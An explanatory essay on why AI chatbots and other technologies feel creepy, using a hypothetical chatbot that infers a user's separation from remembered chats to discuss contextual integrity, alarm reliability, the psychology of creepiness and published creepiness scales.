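# What makes AI feel creepy, and whether the reaction tracks real risk

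## What a report that an AI is creepy can claim

People call an AI system creepy when it seems to know too much about them, when it seems to have a mind, or when it behaves inconsistently. Creepiness is an uneasy feeling that arises when a person cannot tell whether, or how, someone or something is a threat. The complaint is older than chatbots. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, point to more than a decade of research in which people saw the profiles that advertisers and websites had drawn up about them, and found those profiles useful and also creepy. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

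A creepiness report is a user's statement that an AI system, or something it did, felt creepy. The recipient has to work out what the report is evidence of, which may be a serious privacy failure or only the user's surprise.

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a letter about her child's change of school. A few days later she asks how two tenants can split the rest of a lease. She never mentions her relationship. Weeks after that, she asks for quick weekday dinners, and the reply opens by remarking that, as a newly separated parent, she probably has little time to cook. She is newly separated, and she types "that's creepy" into the feedback form.

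The case requires only ordinary technology. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of chatbot memory, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one conversation into the next. Typically, the system keeps notes about the user and adds them to the background instructions the model receives with each new conversation. The model would have received the request for dinners alongside notes about a school and a lease.

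### Four claims in two words

The woman's complaint might support any of these:

1. I felt uneasy.
2. The system broke a norm, meaning a rule that people reasonably expect to hold, whether or not the breach harms anyone.
3. The system poses a risk, meaning that some harm has a certain probability and a certain severity.
4. The system harmed someone, meaning that it set back their interests: they lost money, say, or suffered exposure, manipulation or worse health.

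It is very easy to slide down this list without noticing. But each claim can be true while the next one is false.

People can feel uneasy even when no norm has been broken. If the woman had told the chatbot about her separation in the spring, switched on its memory herself, and then forgotten doing both, the greeting would still give her a jolt. Something similar happened in a study by Monteiro and colleagues, in which 18 regular ChatGPT users shared their chat histories so that a research tool could show them what a language model might infer. They had agreed to this, but 14 of them still gave at least one inference a low comfort rating.

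An AI can also violate a norm without creating much risk. Suppose the chatbot should not have drawn the conclusion, but the woman has already told everybody, nobody else saw the message, and the company deletes the note the same night. The chatbot still acted improperly, but it is hard to name a harm that has a real chance of resulting.

In another version of the case, she has told no one, and she shares the laptop with her mother, who could have read the greeting but happened to be out. The greeting has created a risk but has not yet caused harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, defines risk by the same two elements, the probability of a harm and its severity.

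European judges have had to distinguish breaking a rule from causing harm in a similar case. From 2017, the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings, and concluded that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. He had not consented, but the company did not share the conclusion with anyone. He claimed great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise*, and asked for €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice held that breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation, according to the CJEU's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023). A claimant must also show damage and a causal link, as Privacy Laws & Business' *CJEU* explains.

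The court added that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. If upset can count as damage, saying "I felt uneasy" comes close to saying "it harmed me". When judging reports that an AI is creepy, it is better not to count a brief jolt as harm. Otherwise every report would itself be proof of harm, and there would be nothing left to investigate. Distress that lasts and disrupts someone's sleep does count, because their health is then worse.

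Harm can also occur without unease. If the company had quietly used the same conclusion to steer the woman towards an overpriced loan, she might have lost money without feeling that anything was wrong.

### Memory, inference and covert inference

Memory is what a chatbot stores from earlier conversations and uses again. An inference is a conclusion that a system draws about a user that the user did not state. People often confuse the two, and Monteiro and colleagues separate them as two hops. The system extracts facts from what the user typed on the first hop, then combines them with general knowledge on the second to reach a new conclusion. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help with an email requesting sick leave. She has told it nothing about her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a language model can plausibly guess all three.

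In the invented case, "her child is changing schools" and "she is splitting a lease" are memories, while "she has just separated" is an inference. The inference is correct, but flatmates also split leases, and children change schools for many reasons.

The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. If the woman deletes "newly separated" from a list of stored notes, the system may well infer it again next week, because the facts that led to it are still on file.

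A covert inference is one that a system makes or uses without telling the user or giving her any way to notice. The chatbot may have stored its conclusion about the separation weeks earlier, or the model may have reached it while producing the reply about dinner. She cannot tell which, but the greeting revealed that the inference existed, so she could complain. If the chatbot had only favoured cheap meals for two, its use of the inference would have stayed covert.

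### What kind of norm could it have broken?

The theory that best explains the woman's objection is contextual integrity, which holds that information flows are proper when they fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Secrecy explains it poorly, since she typed the facts in herself, to a company she had chosen to deal with. Helen Nissenbaum, who originated the theory, rejects the idea that privacy means stopping information from moving in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). Clients expect lawyers to disclose their credentials, and doing so harms nobody's privacy. But a good friend who passes on the details of your troubled marriage violates your privacy, even though you told the friend freely.

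Nissenbaum judges a flow by five things: whom the information is about (the subject), who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it moves. She calls these terms, such as consent, confidentiality and notice, the "transmission principle". All five are necessary because a flow can look unchanged on the first four and still differ on the last. For example, a street camera may show the same people a passer-by could see, but unlike the passer-by, whoever is watching the feed is hidden from them.

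Ordinary users seem to care a good deal about the terms. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study in which Tran and colleagues gave 300 ChatGPT users short scenarios to judge. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

Applied to the invented case, the five parts look like this:

| Part of the flow | When she asked for help | Weeks later |
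|---|---|---|
| Subject | Her, her child, a co-tenant | Her, her child, a former partner |
| Sender | Her | The chatbot, from stored notes |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company that runs it | Her, and anyone who can see her screen |
| Type of information | A school move and a lease | The end of a relationship |
| Terms of the flow | To get a letter written and a question answered | Unprompted, in reply to a request about dinner |

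The type and the terms have changed most. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to chatbot memory, uses "contextual migration" for cases like this, in which a system takes information it holds legitimately in one context into another where different norms apply.

Nissenbaum also rejects the assumption, common among companies, that if they may hold some data, they may hold whatever they can infer from it. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers who accept that a shop has a record of their toiletries and vitamins may still object to its knowing about a pregnancy. Her theory predicts unease at such inferences, which is the main theoretical reason to take creepiness seriously as a sign of broken norms.

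The fit is not perfect, though, because "use" is not among the five parts. In the chatbot case, one company held the data throughout, and it mainly changed how it used the data. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add "use", and that she is increasingly persuaded.

A mismatch doesn't settle the question either. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's step-by-step guide in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* allows three outcomes: the flow conforms to the norms, it breaches one, or no norm covers it yet. A breach is only presumed to be a violation. Both a breach and a gap call for a further look at who gains and loses, at values such as fairness and autonomy, and at what the setting is for. Chatbots with long memories are new enough that gaps should be common. A human assistant who had helped with both the letter and the lease would probably have guessed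 at the separation too, but would have known not to start the conversation by mentioning it.

### How good an alarm is the feeling?

Even if the greeting did break a norm, it is only one case. Whether creepiness reports in general deserve attention depends on how often they come with a real problem and how often without one. A smoke alarm illustrates what the answer must take into account.

We can treat a report that an AI is creepy as a fire alarm, and a real violation or harm as the fire. An alarm's hit rate is the share of fires that set it off. Its false alarm rate is the share of occasions without a fire on which it goes off. The base rate is how common fires are, whether or not the alarm sounds. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the alarm should shift a listener's belief towards there being a fire.

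An alarm that is just as likely to sound without a fire as with one has a likelihood ratio of one, so hearing it shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is a fire. In *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) treat any ratio above ten as large. But even when the ratio is large, the most likely explanation can still be innocent if the base rate is low. They give the example of an eye scan with a ratio of 20, used on a patient from a population where 2.5% of people have glaucoma. After a positive scan, the patient's chance of having glaucoma is only a little over one in three.

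Real smoke alarms often go off when there is no fire. Interviewers for the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission paid for, visited 1,060 American households. Of those with smoke alarms, 42% said one had gone off in the past year when there was no fire, and most of them blamed cooking. Only 3% had had an accidental fire, so most of the alarms that sounded in these homes were false.

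Nobody counted the evenings when someone fried onions and the alarm stayed quiet, so the 42% is not strictly a false alarm rate. Creepiness reports are incomplete in the same way. Companies hear from the users who felt uneasy, but seldom from the far larger number who noticed a personal touch in a reply and weren't bothered.

An alarm can be useful even if it is usually false. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and failing to run from a real lion means losing 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. At about that threshold, running is the right choice even though there will be no lion 99 times out of 100. For similar reasons, an easy check of a chatbot's memory can make sense even when most complaints turn out to be unfounded.

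### Reliable about what?

We can't say whether creepiness is "reliable" until we specify what it should detect. The same is true of the smoke alarms in the fire survey. They alerted 21 of the 39 households that had fires, a little over half. Of the 18 households that heard no alarm, only five believed that enough smoke had reached the device. If the alarms' job is to detect smoke at the device rather than fire in the home, they caught roughly 21 out of 26.

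Malaria tests have the same property and are a closer match. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* distinguishes a test's ability to find parasites in the blood from its ability to show that malaria is causing a patient's fever. Where many people carry the parasite, a test can be very good at finding it and still be a weak guide to the cause of a fever.

Creepiness could easily be a fair guide to broken norms but a poor guide to harm. Norms shape what people expect, and Nissenbaum observes that people often react to a breach with surprise or anger. The woman with the chatbot knows something about her own expectations, so her reaction is some evidence of whether the greeting broke a norm. But she can't observe whether the company sold the inference or what a lender will do with it. This is a reason to expect creepiness to track broken norms better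 than harm, though it takes studies to show how much better.

A single likelihood ratio also won't work for every product. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that a test's likelihood ratio varies with the setting and the patients, so a ratio for creepy advertisements may not be useful for chatbots.

Someone with a creepiness report on their desk will be tempted to start with the fix. A better order is this:

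1. Record the reaction. Keep the woman's own words and the reply that prompted them, before anyone offers her an explanation.
2. Find its cause. It might be the stored notes, the guess about her relationship, the familiar tone, or the leap from dinner to separation.
3. Check for a broken norm. Set out the five parts of the flow and compare them with what a user could reasonably expect.
4. Look for harm, including harm she would never have noticed. Find out who else received the inference and what they did with it.
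5. Weigh the report. Ask how often real problems of this kind lead to complaints, how often proper uses do, and how common the problems are to begin with.
6. Decide what to change. The company could stop its chatbot from drawing conclusions about family status. If it only removes the greeting, the complaints will stop and the inference will carry on, now covertly.

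## Why uncertainty about threat and intention feels creepy

The idea that creepiness is unease about an unclear threat comes from research on people, not machines. In *On the nature of creepiness*, McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) tried to explain why some strangers seem creepy, and reported that nobody had studied the question empirically before.

"On the Nature of Creepiness" argues that creepiness is anxiety about whether there is anything to fear, or about what kind of harm might be coming, such as violence, sexual assault or contamination. A mugger who points a gun at you and demands money is terrifying, but most people wouldn't call him creepy, because the danger is clear.

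For someone in that position, staying could be dangerous, but running away from an odd man who has done nothing wrong would be rude and embarrassing. So the person stays, feels uneasy and keeps watching. McAndrew and Koehnke think this unease evolved to keep people alert until they could tell whether they were in danger.

The woman whose chatbot guessed at her separation faced a similar uncertainty. The remark about quick dinners wasn't a threat, but she couldn't know what else the system had inferred about her or who else might find out.

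### A survey about an imagined stranger

To test the idea, McAndrew and Koehnke surveyed 1,341 people online, recruiting them through Facebook, campus emails at an American college and a psychology website. They also encouraged volunteers to forward the link to friends. About three-quarters of respondents were women, and the average age was 29. All of them chose to take a survey they knew was about creepiness, so they may have had stronger views on the subject than most people.

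The respondents first said whether a creepy person was more likely to be male or female, and 95.3% chose male. Men and women gave almost identical answers. Then they imagined that a friend whose judgment they trusted had just met someone "creepy", and rated how likely this person was to have each of 44 traits or habits. They also rated the creepiness of 21 occupations, named two creepy hobbies, and said how far they agreed with 15 statements about creepy people. All ratings ran from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

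| Item | What respondents rated | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the friend before interacting | Likelihood | 4.55 |
| "I am uncomfortable because I cannot predict how he or she will behave" | Agreement | 4.33 |
| Touched the friend frequently | Likelihood | 4.24 |
| Asked for personal details of the friend's family | Likelihood | 4.09 |
| Had greasy hair | Likelihood | 3.90 |
| Clown | Creepiness | 3.71 |
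| Had a mental illness | Likelihood | 3.45 |
| Respondent usually understands a creepy person's intentions | Agreement | 2.96 |
| Creepy person has bad intentions | Agreement | 2.74 |
| Meteorologist | Creepiness | 1.53 |

Watching ranked highest of the 44 traits and also came up among the hobbies. Collecting things was the most common hobby named, with 341 mentions, but 108 people named some form of watching, and many of them thought birdwatchers were creepy. The only occupations that scored clearly above neutral were clowns, taxidermists, sex shop owners and funeral directors.

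These numbers measure what people believe about creepy strangers. Respondents imagined the stranger from the word "creepy" alone, so a score of 3.90 for greasy hair means that they expect creepy strangers to have greasy hair. It doesn't show whether people with greasy hair are dangerous. The same limit applies to the score for mental illness, which would be the same whether it came from a widespread prejudice or a real danger.

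The best evidence for McAndrew and Koehnke's theory is that respondents gave creepy people an average rating of 4.33 for unpredictability. But they didn't rate anyone else, so we can't compare creepy people with people who are frightening but not creepy. A mugger with a gun is also hard to predict. If respondents had rated him 4.33 too, unpredictability would be common to frightening people in general and wouldn't explain why some of them are creepy.

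The item on intentions supports the theory only weakly. Its average score of 2.96 is statistically indistinguishable from 3, which means that on average respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. McAndrew and Koehnke interpret the score as evidence that people seem less creepy when we think we understand what they intend, but it doesn't show that. They would have needed to compare strangers whose intentions were clear with strangers whose intentions were not.

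Respondents who said they couldn't predict creepy people also tended to agree with the statement "I am sure that the person intends to harm me", which is odd if the feeling depends on uncertainty. But, as the theory would predict, respondents leaned slightly against the view that creepy people have bad intentions.

A survey of present-day opinions also can't show that a feeling evolved. People who had learned from films that clowns are sinister would give the same answers as people with an evolved fear of painted faces. McAndrew and Koehnke claim only that their results are consistent with an evolved response, and they call the work a first step.

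### Mimicry, faces and tolerance of ambiguity

Unlike the survey, an experiment can change one thing about a stranger and test whether people react differently. Leander, Chartrand and Bargh (2012) did this in *You Give Me the Chills* with mimicry, which means copying the posture and gestures of the person you are talking to. In the first of their three studies, an experimenter talked with 40 undergraduates, according to Scientific American's *Creepy People Leave You Cold*. The experimenter was either friendly or stiff and professional, and either copied the student's posture or didn't.

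Students who met the friendly experimenter felt colder when the experimenter did not copy them, while those who met the businesslike one felt colder when they were copied. In the other two studies, the effect depended on whether the amount of copying suited the person and the situation, not on the amount itself, and people differed in how much they thought appropriate.

This result is relevant to complaints about chatbots because it suggests that the same friendly gesture can be welcome in one conversation and chilling in another. But Leander and colleagues measured how cold people felt, which isn't the same as feeling creeped out. Smithsonian magazine's *On the Science of Creepiness* treats the two as the same and reports that the subjects "felt creeped out". An experimenter who mimics at the wrong moment also breaks a social rule and becomes harder to read, so the studies can't show which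 of these the students were reacting to.

In a 2017 paper quoted in Improbable Research's *On Creepiness* (2018), Margo Watt and colleagues asked 185 undergraduates to describe in their own words what makes someone creepy. The students mostly mentioned the eyes, and they pictured a thin, dishevelled man between 31 and 50. He resembles the stranger in McAndrew and Koehnke's survey, which is some evidence that the survey's list of 44 traits didn't create that picture. But the students were still describing a mental image, and most of them were also young women. In a second study, 48 students rated photographs of white men's faces for creepiness, trustworthiness and attractiveness.

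If ambiguity makes things creepy, people who are less tolerant of it should be creeped out more easily. In *Explorations in Creepiness*, McAndrew, Doriscar and Schmidt (2024) tested this on 278 students and other adults. Participants completed questionnaires on tolerance of ambiguity and on "not just right experiences", the sense that something is slightly off. They then rated 25 images, of which 12 were ordinary and 13 were chosen because they seemed creepy or confusing to the researchers.

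As predicted, people who were less tolerant of ambiguity found the ambiguous or creepy images creepier, more confusing and more disturbing. So did people who often had the sense that something was off. McAndrew and colleagues conclude that the need to resolve ambiguity triggers the feeling, but a correlation can't establish this, because a generally anxious person might score high on everything. A better test would show everyone the same image and explain it to only half of them.

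The study shows that reports of creepiness depend partly on who makes them. A questionnaire partly predicted how creepy different people found the same picture. Women in the study were generally more easily creeped out by the creepy and confusing images than men, and in the 2016 survey older people said they were less anxious around creepy strangers than younger people did. A company whose product becomes popular with a younger audience could therefore receive more complaints without having changed anything.

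### Does there have to be a mind?

A threat can be uncertain without being creepy. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2024), in *What Is Creepiness, and What Makes ChatGPT Creepy?*, gives three examples: doubting that a footbridge will hold your weight, wondering whether an aggressive dog can jump its fence, and wondering whether a stranger's cough will make you ill.

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and the horror scholar Mathias Clasen proposed an amendment in 2023. They argue that the uncertainty has to be about another mind. We normally mentalise, or work out what others think and want, to predict what they will do. The researchers say we get the creeps when we can't do this and the failure, which they call "disrupted mentalization", makes someone seem dangerously unpredictable.

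The coughing stranger shows how the amendment works. If he starts coughing into people's faces and doesn't seem to care, he becomes creepy, because we start to wonder what he is thinking and what else he might do. Some philosophers treat the creeps as a moral emotion, and would say that his indifference to other people is itself part of what unsettles us. The dog isn't creepy, even though it has a mind, because we know what it wants and doubt only whether it can clear the fence.

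The amendment narrows McAndrew and Koehnke's theory without replacing it. They partly anticipated it when they compared creepiness to our readiness to assume that a noise in a dark alley comes from someone who means us harm. Both theories need threat to explain why 95.3% of respondents thought creepy people were more likely to be men. Men are more violent on average, but there's no obvious reason to think their minds are harder to read.

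Several findings make more sense with the amendment. Watt's students pointed to the eyes, and Kjeldgaard-Christiansen observes that people look there for one another's intentions and emotions. Clowns paint over their expressions. The occupation scores are stronger evidence. Garbage collectors and taxidermists both handle things that most people would rather not touch, but garbage collectors scored only 2.25 and taxidermists 3.69. If respondents had been worried only about contamination, the scores should have been much closer. But people assume that a garbage collector needs a job, whereas they wonder why someone would choose to work with dead animals. McAndrew seems to agree, as he told Smithsonian magazine that an interest in dead things alarms people because the person might be different in other unpleasant ways.

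Places and objects are harder to explain with the amendment. The 2024 study found the same link with ambiguity for images of places and things as for images of people. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen replies that graveyards are creepy because we imagine ghosts in them, and that the wind at night is creepy because it sounds like a person wailing. This may well be true, but the same reply could be used against almost any counterexample, since people can imagine a mind behind nearly anything in the dark. The reply would be more convincing if someone showed that people who don't think of ghosts find graveyards less creepy.

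*The underwood project*, a paper on a virtual environment for studying ambiguous threats, describes a swimmer at night who feels something large brush against her leg but has no idea what it is. The paper links creepiness to this mixture of threat and uncertainty about its source. The original theory easily covers this case, but the amended one applies only if the swimmer is wondering what the thing wants.

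The 2.96 also fits poorly with the amendment. If creepiness came from failing to read minds, respondents should have firmly denied understanding creepy people's intentions, and they didn't. The women even tended to think they knew one of those intentions, rating the statement that the creepy person "has a sexual interest in me" 3.51 on average, compared with 2.99 for the men.

This may be compatible with the 4.33 for unpredictability, because people can know what someone wants without knowing what he will do about it. A woman can be fairly sure what the man on the night bus wants and still have no idea whether he will get off at her stop. Similarly, a user may know that a company wants to sell her things and be uneasy because she can't tell how far it will go to do it.

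The two theories predict that people will report different problems with AI. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen points out that most of the threats people see in ChatGPT, such as political bias or help with writing malware, aren't creepy, however uncertain. A chatbot becomes creepy when it seems to be hiding thoughts or wishes of its own. On this view, the uncanny valley, the proposed dip in liking for things that are almost human, is a special case of this. A device can also be creepy because of the people behind it. In one incident that Kjeldgaard-Christiansen takes from a 2019 study, a couple were kissing when a phone on the coffee table said, "and you thought I wasn't listening". The couple could have worried about the phone's intentions or those of whoever had access to its microphone.

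If the amendment is right, a chatbot that gets a medicine's dose wrong is more like the footbridge. Users who notice the error may be alarmed, but they won't call it creepy, so a company that looks only at reports of creepiness will miss it.

### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

Most people who seem creepy are probably harmless, but the feeling may still work well as an alarm, for the same reason that Nesse's animal should often run from a lion that isn't there. According to this error-management argument, a good alarm errs towards the less harmful mistake. McAndrew and Koehnke apply it to a walker who hears a noise in a dark alley and can't tell whether it's a stray cat or an attacker.

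Suppose that missing a real threat costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. Call the cost of a false alarm 1 and the probability of a real threat *p*. If the walker reacts, she pays 1 whenever there is no threat, so her expected cost is 1 − *p*. If she doesn't react, she pays 50 whenever there is one, so her expected cost is 50*p*. Reacting is the better choice when

1 − *p* < 50*p*, which means *p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

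This assumes that reacting prevents all of the harm and costs nothing extra when the threat is real. (Nesse's lion gave a round 1 in 100 because the animal burns the same calories whether or not the lion exists.)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed attack does 50, and 40 of 1,000 noises in alleys come from attackers. Someone who reacts to every noise has 960 false alarms, which do 960 units of harm. Someone who never reacts misses 40 attacks, which do 2,000. Reacting every time is therefore better, even though it is wrong 96% of the time. If only 10 of the noises came from attackers, always reacting would do 990 units of harm and never reacting would do 500, so it would be better never to react.

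Reactions that take less effort make sense at even lower probabilities. A person who feels creeped out usually doesn't run. McAndrew says that the signals are too unclear to justify anything desperate, and that the feeling focuses attention on whatever caused it. If stopping to look takes a tenth as much effort as a full alarm, and still prevents the harm, it is worthwhile once the chance of a threat passes 1 in 501. People seem to behave roughly this way. *The underwood project* describes a study in which participants said how they would respond to threatening situations. The more ambiguous the situation, the more likely they were to say they would investigate first.

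One result from the 2024 study doesn't fit well with the idea that creepiness keeps people watching. Participants who were more prone to the sense that something was off spent less time looking at the creepy or confusing images. Perhaps they wanted to get away from them, or perhaps they had no reason to keep looking, since a picture on a screen won't do anything.

The error-management argument would justify almost any oversensitive alarm, so it doesn't by itself show that creepiness is useful. The walker who reacted to all 1,000 noises didn't need a special feeling to guide her. A useless alarm can be wrong just as often as a good one. To be worth having, the feeling also needs a likelihood ratio above one, meaning it must be more likely to occur when there is a threat than when there isn't.

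The 50 is also made up. Nobody has measured the real ratio for strangers in alleys, let alone for chatbots. And the calculation leaves out the harm a false alarm does to the person who sets it off. If avoiding a harmless man hurts him enough to raise the total harm of a false alarm from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 1 in 51 to 1 in 11. This harm can be serious. In TED's *What makes a person creepy?* (2019), the psychologist Julia Shaw says she and her colleagues found that mock jurors needed less evidence to convict people who looked unattractive and untrustworthy.

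### Has anyone checked the alarm against conduct?

Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, which would compare creepiness ratings of real people with what those people had done or later did. Creepiness therefore has no known hit rate or false alarm rate, even for the strangers it supposedly evolved to detect.

The nearest attempt is a master's thesis, *Perceptions of Sexual Dangerousness* (Culbertson-Faegre, 2011), which tested whether people could identify sexual offenders from photographs. In the first study, people who received feedback on practice photographs did better on later ones, but the improvement was only marginally significant, and the second study did not replicate it. The participants were also judging how dangerous the men were rather than how creepy they seemed.

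There is more research on whether a face looks trustworthy. Shaw describes a 2008 experiment by Stephen Porter and colleagues, who showed participants 34 photographs of men. Half had won the Nobel Peace Prize or the Order of Canada, and half were from the America's Most Wanted list. Participants judged 49% of the criminals untrustworthy and 63% of the prizewinners trustworthy. If they judged the other 37% of prizewinners untrustworthy, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3 (49/37). Someone who thought a stranger had a 2% chance of being dangerous should therefore raise that estimate to about 2.6% after seeing an untrustworthy face.

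Watt and colleagues later reused 15 of these photographs. According to Shaw, attractive men seemed trustworthy whether they were prizewinners or criminals. She concludes that our sense of creepiness is "poorly calibrated". This is plausible, but most of her evidence is about trustworthiness.

One small experiment with such extreme cases can't settle much. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) combined many studies in two meta-analyses and found that people can judge trustworthiness from faces with some accuracy, but so little that it is unlikely to be of practical use.

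People may judge danger more accurately when they can see more than a face. *Is threat in the way they move?*, a study of how people judge strangers from still images and from the way they walk, cites research in which judgments of how threatening a person seemed accurately reflected how aggressive that person generally was. The highest-rated trait in McAndrew and Koehnke's survey was a behavior, watching someone before approaching them. That may be a much better clue to danger than greasy hair, and a study that used only photographs would miss it. A proper test would be to film strangers talking to each other, have viewers rate how creepy each one seemed, and compare the ratings with independent records of how those strangers had treated people.

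## Recording the reaction with questions and scales

A test like that would need a way to measure how creepy something seems. Early studies usually asked a single question, such as how creepy something was, from "not at all creepy" to "very creepy". Since 2018, researchers have published three longer questionnaires, known as scales, that cover situations, technology in general and voice assistants. On these, people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines the answers into a score.

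### A scale for situations

Langer and König (2018), in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, split creepiness into two parts, each with five statements. "Emotional creepiness" is the unpleasant feeling, and its statements are about feeling queasy, uneasy, vaguely afraid or threatened, and about sensing something shady. "Creepy ambiguity" is uncertainty about the situation, and its statements are about not knowing how to judge it, how to behave, what to expect, what was going on or what was happening to oneself.

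To choose the statements, Langer and König showed 300 Americans a video filmed from the point of view of someone whose computer freezes. The person starts texting a friend for help. Before they send the message, a stranger from "Computer Solutions" rings, describes the fault exactly and offers to fix it. The video ends without explanation.

Langer and König started with 14 statements and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They dropped four that didn't clearly belong to either part of the scale. One of these was "This situation was unpredictable". That result fits a little poorly with McAndrew and Koehnke's theory, which emphasizes unpredictability.

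In a second study, 302 Germans watched the same video, and their answers fell into the same two groups. A third study compared the scores of 153 people, mostly students, with their answers to other questionnaires. The table shows the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1.

| Other measure | Correlation with creepiness score |
|---|---|
| Privacy concerns | 0.36 |
| Anxiety about computers | 0.27 |
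| Feeling able to control the situation | −0.39 |
| Finding it clear what was going on | −0.27 |
| Extraversion | −0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.06 |

Greater clarity was linked to a lower score on the ambiguity part of the scale (−0.34), but had no significant link to the emotional part. A good explanation might therefore clear up a user's confusion without making her less uneasy. Testing this would require explaining the phone call to only half of the viewers.

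For the last study, a man and a woman, both aged 26, approached 128 people in a public place and asked them to fill in the scale about being approached. They had instructions to be polite but not to smile. People gave higher scores at night than during the day, as Langer and König had predicted. But the woman scored as creepier than the man, although nearly everyone in McAndrew and Koehnke's survey had expected the opposite. Langer and König suggest that people found an unsmiling woman more unusual. With only one experimenter of each sex, the difference could also have come from something about these two people.

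The experimenters were harmless at any hour, so the extra creepiness at night was a false alarm. A creepiness scale is supposed to measure the feeling, so it can work as intended and still give high scores to something safe.

### A scale for technology

*Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale, which is meant to let designers compare devices before releasing them. The scale has eight statements in three parts. Implied malice is the impression that the people behind a device have bad intentions. Undesirability covers devices that seem out of place or embarrassing, and unpredictability covers not knowing what a device is for or what it will do.

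Suppose the woman whose chatbot guessed at her separation fills in the scale:

| Part | Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied malice | 1. I think that the designer of this system had immoral intentions. | 4 | 4 |
| Implied malice | 2. The design of this system is unethical. | 5 | 5 |
| Undesirability | 3. People will laugh at me if I use this system in public. | 1 | 1 |
| Undesirability | 4. I would feel uneasy wearing this system in public. | 4 | 4 |
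| Undesirability | 5. The system looks bizarre to me. | 4 | 4 |
| Unpredictability | 6. This system looks as expected. | 2 | 6 |
| Unpredictability | 7. I don't know what the purpose of the system is. | 5 | 5 |
| Unpredictability | 8. This system has a clear purpose. | 4 | 4 |

She can't wear a chatbot, so she ticks the middle box for statement 4. Agreeing with statements 6 and 8 makes a system less creepy, so for those two the points are 8 minus the answer. Implied malice has only two statements, and multiplying their sum by 1.5 gives it the same weight as the other parts:

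- Implied malice: (4 + 5) × 1.5 = 13.5
- Undesirability: 1 + 4 + 4 = 9
- Unpredictability: 6 + 5 + 4 = 15
- Total: 13.5 + 9 + 15 = 37.5

Totals can range from 9 to 63. Someone who ticked the middle box every time would get 36, so her score is just above neutral.

A score such as 37.5 is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with. Woźniak and colleagues showed 100 people a video of someone logging into a computer, either by typing a password or with a headset that supposedly recognised the user's brain waves. They chose the headset because people in earlier research had found such devices creepy. The keyboard averaged 22.24 and the headset 35.12. The scale clearly distinguished the two, but even the headset scored slightly below neutral, and an ordinary keyboard scored well above the minimum. Woźniak and colleagues advise comparing only technologies used in the same context.

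Of the three parts, undesirability accounted for 7.3 points of the gap of almost 13, and implied malice for only 2. Much of the gap may just be that people would feel silly wearing a brain-wave headset.

The total creepiness score had almost no correlation with how useful people thought the technology was (0.03), but people who found it creepier were less inclined to use it (−0.42). So a company can't assume that people find a feature creepy because they see no use for it, or that a useful feature won't put them off.

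Woźniak and colleagues designed the scale for first impressions, and say they don't know how well it works over longer periods. When 20 people rated the same small robot twice, at least two weeks apart, their scores were fairly consistent, but the robot hadn't changed in between. A chatbot with a memory may seem ordinary on the first day and creepy two months later, once it has learned enough to guess that its user is going through a separation.

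### A scale for voice assistants

Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues (2023), in *Creepy Assistant*, thought that voice assistants needed a scale of their own, because they are always listening and people treat them as having personalities. They tested 88 statements and kept seven, which say that the assistant:

1. leaves the user with little control
2. acts against the user's interests
3. is deceptive
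4. could harm users by accident
5. collects too much data
6. ignores social norms
7. isn't useful enough to justify using it.

The score is the sum of the answers, from 7 to 49. In the main test, 100 people who had used a voice assistant each watched one of two videos. The assistant that whispered and corrected itself at odd moments averaged 36.70, and the one that did ordinary things such as playing music averaged 22.10. This gap is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems, because Phinnemore and colleagues wrote both scripts to touch on all seven statements, and an assistant scripted to be deceptive should score higher on deception.

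The scale didn't work well for people who had never used a voice assistant. Their answers didn't fit together in the expected way, and they gave even the ordinary assistant a higher average score than users did (26.00 against 21.92). A company that surveys only its existing customers will miss this group, some of whom may have avoided the product because they find it creepy.

None of the seven statements mentions a feeling. A privacy lawyer could agree with all of them and get the maximum score without feeling uneasy. The scores correlate strongly with those on the technology scale (0.68 in the main test), but only one statement on that scale mentions unease, and it is the one about wearing the system in public. Of the three scales, Langer and König's comes closest to measuring creepiness itself for a chatbot.

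### Wearing a chatbot

The statement about wearing a system made sense for the devices that Woźniak and colleagues used to develop their scale. Two of their four test prototypes attached to the skin. (Another was a remote-controlled bottom wiper, which may explain the statement about people laughing.)

In *Applying the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to Social Robots*, Turner, Bowen and colleagues tested the scale on six commercial robots, with the five researchers as raters. The scale includes a statement about wearing the technology, but none of the robots were wearable. Some raters took the statement literally, while others took it to mean interacting with the robot in public, so they were answering different questions.

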